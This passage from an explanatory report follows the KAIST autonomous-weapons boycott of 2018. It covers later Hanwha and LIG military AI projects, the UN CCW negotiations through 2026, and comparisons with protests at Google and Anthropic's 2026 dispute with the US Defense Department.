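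The newest project is one of five regional hubs that the defense ministry is setting up for military AI. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reported that KAIST would support the hub in Daejeon, which will work on agentic AI, software that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The ministry assigned automated target recognition for the air force to a different hub, in southern Seoul. This formally keeps KAIST's hub away from the most sensitive subject, but the ministry also plans joint research across all five hubs, and uses of agentic AI could range from office paperwork to planning an attack.

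### Hanwha Aerospace's unmanned vehicles

The Autonomy Hub has the best-documented link to a specific armed machine. Hanwha Aerospace, the sister company of Hanwha Systems that inherited the SGR-A1 sentry gun, opened the hub at KAIST in July 2023. Researchers there would develop software that lets a military vehicle recognize rough terrain, plan a route across it and estimate its position when an enemy jams its radio signals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. The work was to last until the first half of 2026. Lee Kwang-hyung, who had succeeded Shin as KAIST's president, attended the opening. Shin's statement had not said whether it would bind his successors.

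A KAIST laboratory later finished an off-road driving project for Hanwha Aerospace that was probably part of the hub. According to KAIST's *Our Lab Successfully Completes A Project with Hanwha Aerospace*, the team wrote software for planning paths, exploring unknown ground and avoiding moving obstacles, and demonstrated it at a Hanwha plant.

Hanwha Aerospace already had a vehicle, the Arion-SMET, that could use such software. South Korea's procurement agency selected it in July 2026, and the army is to receive it from 2028. According to the Korean-language *On Land, in the Air and at Sea* (Choi, 2026), the vehicle carries a remotely controlled weapon station whose cameras can watch an area up to 5 km away by day, and an operator can control it from more than 10 km away. The company wants its unmanned vehicles to carry out missions fully autonomously by 2035.

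KAIST's published contribution is about driving. A vehicle that finds its own way to a hill and then waits for an operator to fire is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Shin's promise bound only KAIST, so it would not prevent Hanwha Aerospace from later letting the vehicle choose its targets too. There is no public evidence that the company plans this, since a "fully autonomous mission" might just be reconnaissance. There is also no public evidence that KAIST's software is in the version the army is buying.

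### The sale of the cluster munitions business

Hanwha left the cluster munitions business in late 2020. Hanwha Corporation first moved it into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI), which had about 220 employees. Park So-yeon reported in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business* that Hanwha announced in November it was selling 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares for 7.8 billion won. That price valued the whole business at 10 billion won, the amount Hanwha promised KAIST for space research half a year later. The buyer was Defense K, a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI. Hanwha gave the remaining shares to the transferring employees as part of their compensation.

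The reported reasons for the sale were commercial. Hanwha had first planned to keep the business as a subsidiary but decided to sell because cluster munitions were hurting its sales abroad, according to Hwang in *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*. For example, Hanwha Solutions, the group's solar energy company, tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and then gave up. Norway's exclusion, by then twelve years old, was a public sign of the same problem. Hwang did not mention KAIST or the boycott.

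The signatories had also given Hanwha little reason to sell. They threatened KAIST rather than the company, asked for nothing on cluster munitions, and ended the boycott more than two years before the sale. The publicity of April 2018 may have further damaged Hanwha's reputation, but nothing connects it to the failed Dutch business of the same year. On this evidence, the boycott played little or no part in the sale.

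A defense industry official told Hwang that companies were paying more attention to safety as the trend moved from older weapons of mass destruction to AI weapons. The official seems to have seen AI weapons, which Walsh and his colleagues considered the danger, as part of a cleaner future.

Norway's Council on Ethics wrote to Hanwha in the spring of 2021. The company replied that it had sold its whole stake in KDI and would not make cluster munitions again. In its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021), dated 27 May, the council advised the central bank to end the exclusion. It relied on the company's emails and cited no inspection of its own. The council also wrote that KDI had taken over production, so Hanwha's exit did not mean South Korea had stopped making cluster munitions.

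### Hanwha Systems' military AI

Hanwha Systems moved further into command systems, the field of the center's first project. In November 2020 it became the preferred bidder for a 15 billion won, four-year project to help commanders understand a battlefield. In *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor*, Yang called the project the first active use of AI in South Korea's military command systems. In August 2026 the company and Naver Cloud became preferred bidders for a 24.2 billion won project to build a language model for military command by February 2030, according to Kang's Korean-language report on the *Defense LLM* project (2026). Neither report mentions KAIST.

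The company showed these technologies working together on 3 August 2026, in an exercise with the navy at Busan. In the scenario, enemy mines had closed the port. A language model drew up a search plan, and an unmanned boat and an underwater drone searched for the mines. Detection software then marked the places to sweep, and a minesweeper and an unmanned boat went to clear them, according to Choi's Korean-language *Hundreds of Drones, Who Commands Them?* (2026). The mines were simulated, however, and Hanwha's boats do not yet have sweeping equipment, according to IANS's *South Korean Navy conducts 1st undersea mine-sweeping trial* (2026).

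The human part of the exercise was aboard the minesweeper *Ongjin*, where an "AI staff officer" analyzed the weather and currents and advised the ship's commander. The *Ongjin* and the unmanned boats used its report to set up their search zones. The commander could presumably reject the advice, but neither Choi nor IANS described a point at which the commander had to approve the plan, or what the boats would have done without approval. Whether approval was required hardly matters for mines, which Walsh was happy to leave to robots, but it would matter a great deal if the navy used the same sequence of planning, searching and marking against ships with crews.

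Commanders may also have little time to check such advice. In May 2026, LIG D&A, KAIST's other partner, formerly LIG Nex1, linked four unmanned boats to a simulator and ran them through mock battles, including one that went from detecting a submarine to firing a torpedo. Choi reported that the company said its command system had cut the time from detection to engagement to about a tenth.

Engineers from LIG D&A and Hanwha Systems discussed human control at a naval seminar in June 2026. Kim Jae-kyung, head of research at LIG D&A, said that people must remain in the system and that the military could use AI only if its behavior could be explained. His counterpart at Hanwha Systems, Hong Yoon-seok, said it was somewhat regrettable that nobody valued a weapon without AI any more. Hong was cautious about full autonomy but did not reject it, according to Choi's Korean-language *The Future Navy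 Needs AI-Based Combat Systems* (2026). He thought that how far people came to trust the AI would determine whether weapons became fully or only partly autonomous.

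## The UN talks and later protests by AI researchers, 2018 to 2026

### The Geneva session of April 2018

The CCW's expert group met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. Walsh had hoped the dispute would add urgency to the talks, but it ended on the opening day, when he called off the boycott.

The expert group discusses the subject and writes reports, but it cannot ban anything. The annual meeting of the treaty's member states decides whether the group continues and with what task. Any interested state may attend the group's meetings, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). Negotiations on a ban would need a mandate from the member states, who decide by consensus, so a single government can block them by continuing to object.

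Before the session, 22 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons: Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, the Holy See, Iraq, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Uganda, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined them during the week. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked, however, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production. That ban would have allowed a laboratory to do everything the boycott's signatories feared KAIST was doing.

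France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it. Any one of the five could have blocked a mandate to negotiate.

Almost every state that spoke wanted humans to keep control over weapons, but they could not agree on how to describe that control. Wareham heard "meaningful", "appropriate", "necessary" and "significant". Shin had adopted the concept of meaningful human control in his promise only days before. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, wrote in a summary that the concept still had to be "elaborated and clarified".

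The 84 participating states ended the week without a formal decision, but the Future of Life Institute saw growing momentum towards a framework for defining the weapons.

The boycott brought publicity, but it is less clear whether it added urgency. Wareham's report notes that the call for a boycott "attracted media interest in the lead-up to the meeting", and it lists both her letter about the center and Shin's statement among the events beforehand. Her account of what governments debated does not mention KAIST. She also does not connect the boycott with the four new supporters of a ban, which had other influences. One of the four, Djibouti, is an African state, and the African states had held their own seminar on the subject in March.

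An earlier appeal by scientists also gives little reason to expect quick results. In December 2017, 116 scientists asked Belgium to support a ban, but four months later it was still not on the list. Belgium and six other states proposed treaty negotiations in 2026, but too much had happened since the letter to give it much credit.

On the opening day in Geneva, the Campaign invited Johan Henrik Andresen to speak at a side event. He chaired Norway's Council on Ethics, which eleven years earlier had recommended excluding Hanwha Corporation over cluster munitions.

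### South Korea's position

In April 2018, South Korea had not called for a ban, and Wareham did not count it among the five states that openly rejected new law. It had taken part in the talks since they began in 2014, when its ambassador, Ahn Young-jip, addressed the first meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) summarized South Korea's stated aims as using robots to protect soldiers in dangerous work, such as removing improvised bombs, and promoting civilian robotics. In 2015, South Korea also warned about weapons without meaningful human control. These views are compatible with funding research into military AI, which South Korea did.

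KAIST's speaker at the 2016 meeting, David Shim, gave a presentation called "Mapping autonomy". He is presumably the David Hyunchul Shim whose team later had a humanoid robot steer a navy vessel.

Wareham was blunter about South Korea in public than in her letter to its foreign minister. In *Time is running out*, an article for the first day of the session, she listed South Korea, the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries developing or using weapons with decreasing human control.

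South Korea has since put its main diplomatic effort into the broader subject of military AI in general. It sponsored a resolution on this with the Netherlands, which a committee of the UN General Assembly first adopted in November 2024, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). On 30 October 2026 the committee adopted the third version with the support of 171 states. That version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). A resolution on responsible use assumes that armies will use AI, which suits a country that is building its own military AI and wants a say in the rules.

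The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that South Korea also voted for a separate resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2024. The resolution set up a new forum for discussion but did not commit South Korea to a ban. The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted for it too, although all three had rejected new law in 2018.

### The talks from 2019 to 2026

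In 2019 the CCW's member states adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not ban any particular weapon.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where no single government can block a resolution. A December 2024 resolution, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called the second ever on autonomous weapons, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states supported a resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. General Assembly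 resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does.

In Geneva, the expert group had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. It finished on 5 September, when nearly 130 countries agreed on the text with the working characterization, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They reached agreement partly by cutting much of what the draft said about controlling lethal autonomous weapons.

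The Korean journalist Oh Se-jin (2026) compared the final report with the chair's draft of 5 June, which had required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the behavior of their autonomous weapons. Oh showed why this matters with an example close to the object recognition planned at KAIST's center. Software trained to recognize soldiers carrying rifles might learn to look for people holding something long and thin, and may then pick out a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Without records of what the weapon detected and did, investigators might never find out why it fired.

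Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered that AI and robotics researchers already used them, and offered definitions. The representative defined traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct them. Turkey's delegates said that nobody could realistically expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan's delegates replied that they weren't asking for absolute predictability, but all four requirements were dropped.

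The final report also dropped several other safeguards:

| Provision in the June draft | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | Prohibited use where the user could not anticipate and limit an attack's effects as the laws of war require |
| Changes during a mission | Barred substantial changes to targets or mission limits unless a human made or approved them |
| Number of attacks | Limited how many times a weapon could engage on its own |
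| Production and transfer | Told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully |
| Later modifications | Required a legal review when changes affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets |

The provision on changes during a mission would have resolved part of Walsh's question about the submerged submarine. Under it, the vehicle could not have substantially altered its targets while out of contact, and engineers could have designed the vehicle to follow such a rule.

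Israel's delegation argued against the provision on foreseeable effects. It said the laws of war require commanders to make a reasonable estimate from the information they have, but do not make a weapon's lawful use depend on foreseeing its effects, since unexpected things happen constantly in battle. The American delegation considered the provision redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria's delegates were baffled, and said the wording reflected existing law and had been in the draft for a long time without anyone questioning it.

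Delegates also disagreed over word order. The draft spoke of "human judgement and control", and some states wanted "control and human judgement". Pakistan had distinguished the two ideas in 2025. Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. Control is the practical ability to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Portugal and Pakistan feared that the second wording would allow control without human involvement, because "human" would describe only judgement. The boycott letter and Shin's promise both depended on the idea of "human control", which, by Oh's account, the United States and others removed from the text.

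*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had made many of the cuts in the final 15 hours. Oh's account also gives Israel and India some of the responsibility, since they had objected openly days earlier.

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the account explains well how consensus works in practice.

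Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, objections had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

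The majority made these concessions to keep the support of Russia and the United States, without which there would have been no agreement. The agreement gives states two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but does not commit them to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that the glass could look half empty. Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the open letters of 2015 and 2017, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

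Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to negotiate it outside the CCW. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions did this for their 2008 convention, after failing to get a ban within the CCW. South Korea did not join, so Hanwha could go on making them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would have the same weakness. It might still make the weapons a problem for companies that sell or raise money abroad, as cluster munitions became for Hanwha.

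### The boycott compared with later protests

With no treaty in force, much of the pressure on developers has come from AI researchers and other technology workers. In his 2020 study *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield discussed the KAIST boycott with other cases. He attributed the researchers' successes to their shared culture, which helped them agree on what to oppose, and their scarce skills, which gave them bargaining power with employers.

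Belfield's first explanation fits KAIST well, since Walsh gathered signatories from around the world in about two weeks. The second, scarcity, fits less well because the signatories did not work for KAIST and could not threaten to resign. They could withhold only their collaboration and the prestige that came with it. The protests at Google fit the second explanation better.

| Case | Demand | Leverage | Who bore the cost | What the protest won |
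|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, April 2018 | A promise from the president | Refusal to collaborate | KAIST's researchers, had the boycott continued | The promise |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract and a ban on building "warfare technology" | Employees' labor | Staff who resigned; Google, which gave up the work | No renewal, and a limited pledge on weapons |
| Researchers' pledge, July 2018 | National and international laws against lethal autonomous weapons | The signatories' reputations | The signatories, if they turned down work | Commitments from the signatories themselves |
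| Google, 2025 | Limits on the company's military work | Internal criticism and union organizing | Staff who took part | No return of the pledge |
| Anthropic and the Department of War, 2026 | Permission for all lawful military uses, demanded by the government | Federal contracts and a possible blacklisting | Anthropic | No agreement in February |

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used machine learning to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, a task similar to the object recognition planned at KAIST. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to Google about it on 13 March 2018, eight days after its letter about the center. The New York Times reported the Google employees' protest on 4 April, the day Walsh released the boycott letter. More than 3,000 employees had already signed by then, so the boycott cannot have started their protest.

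After the April session in Geneva, the Future of Life Institute encouraged readers in the technology industry to sign an open letter from the Tech Workers Coalition, which asked Google, Amazon and Microsoft to stay out of the business of war. This is evidence that the two campaigns shared an audience, but it falls well short of showing that one inspired the other.

In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out the following year. It also published principles that ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Like Shin's promise, the principles did not rule out components such as object-recognition software. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

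The employees' win was easier to check than the KAIST signatories' win, because people inside a company can often tell whether a contract has ended. But the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, including Palantir.

In July 2018, more than 2,000 individuals and over 150 organizations signed a pledge organized by the Future of Life Institute. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against such weapons. The signatories could keep their promise without concessions from anyone else, but the pledge had no mechanism for checking compliance, and people who had never intended to build weapons gave up nothing by signing.

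Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2018 pledge, which concerned only lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 he co-wrote the blog post that accompanied Google's removal of its own weapons promise from its principles. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. This did not technically break the 2018 pledge, but Google's promise had lasted less than seven years, and the company could withdraw it without outside approval. Employees criticized the change internally, and that spring some of DeepMind's London staff sought to unionize, partly over the company's military ties. Google did not restore the promise in response.

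Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US military under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. Employees of rival companies had meanwhile signed an open letter supporting the two limits.

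Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also narrower than that of the KAIST signatories. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them safely, an objection that might not apply to a better system. Bengio argued in 2018 that machines do not understand moral values, a problem that better software would not solve as easily.

In the dispute, Anthropic kept its limits in February 2026 even though its customer was threatening to punish it for them. KAIST has never publicly faced such consequences for refusing. Shin made his promise to end a boycott, and KAIST could keep it while expanding its defense research.
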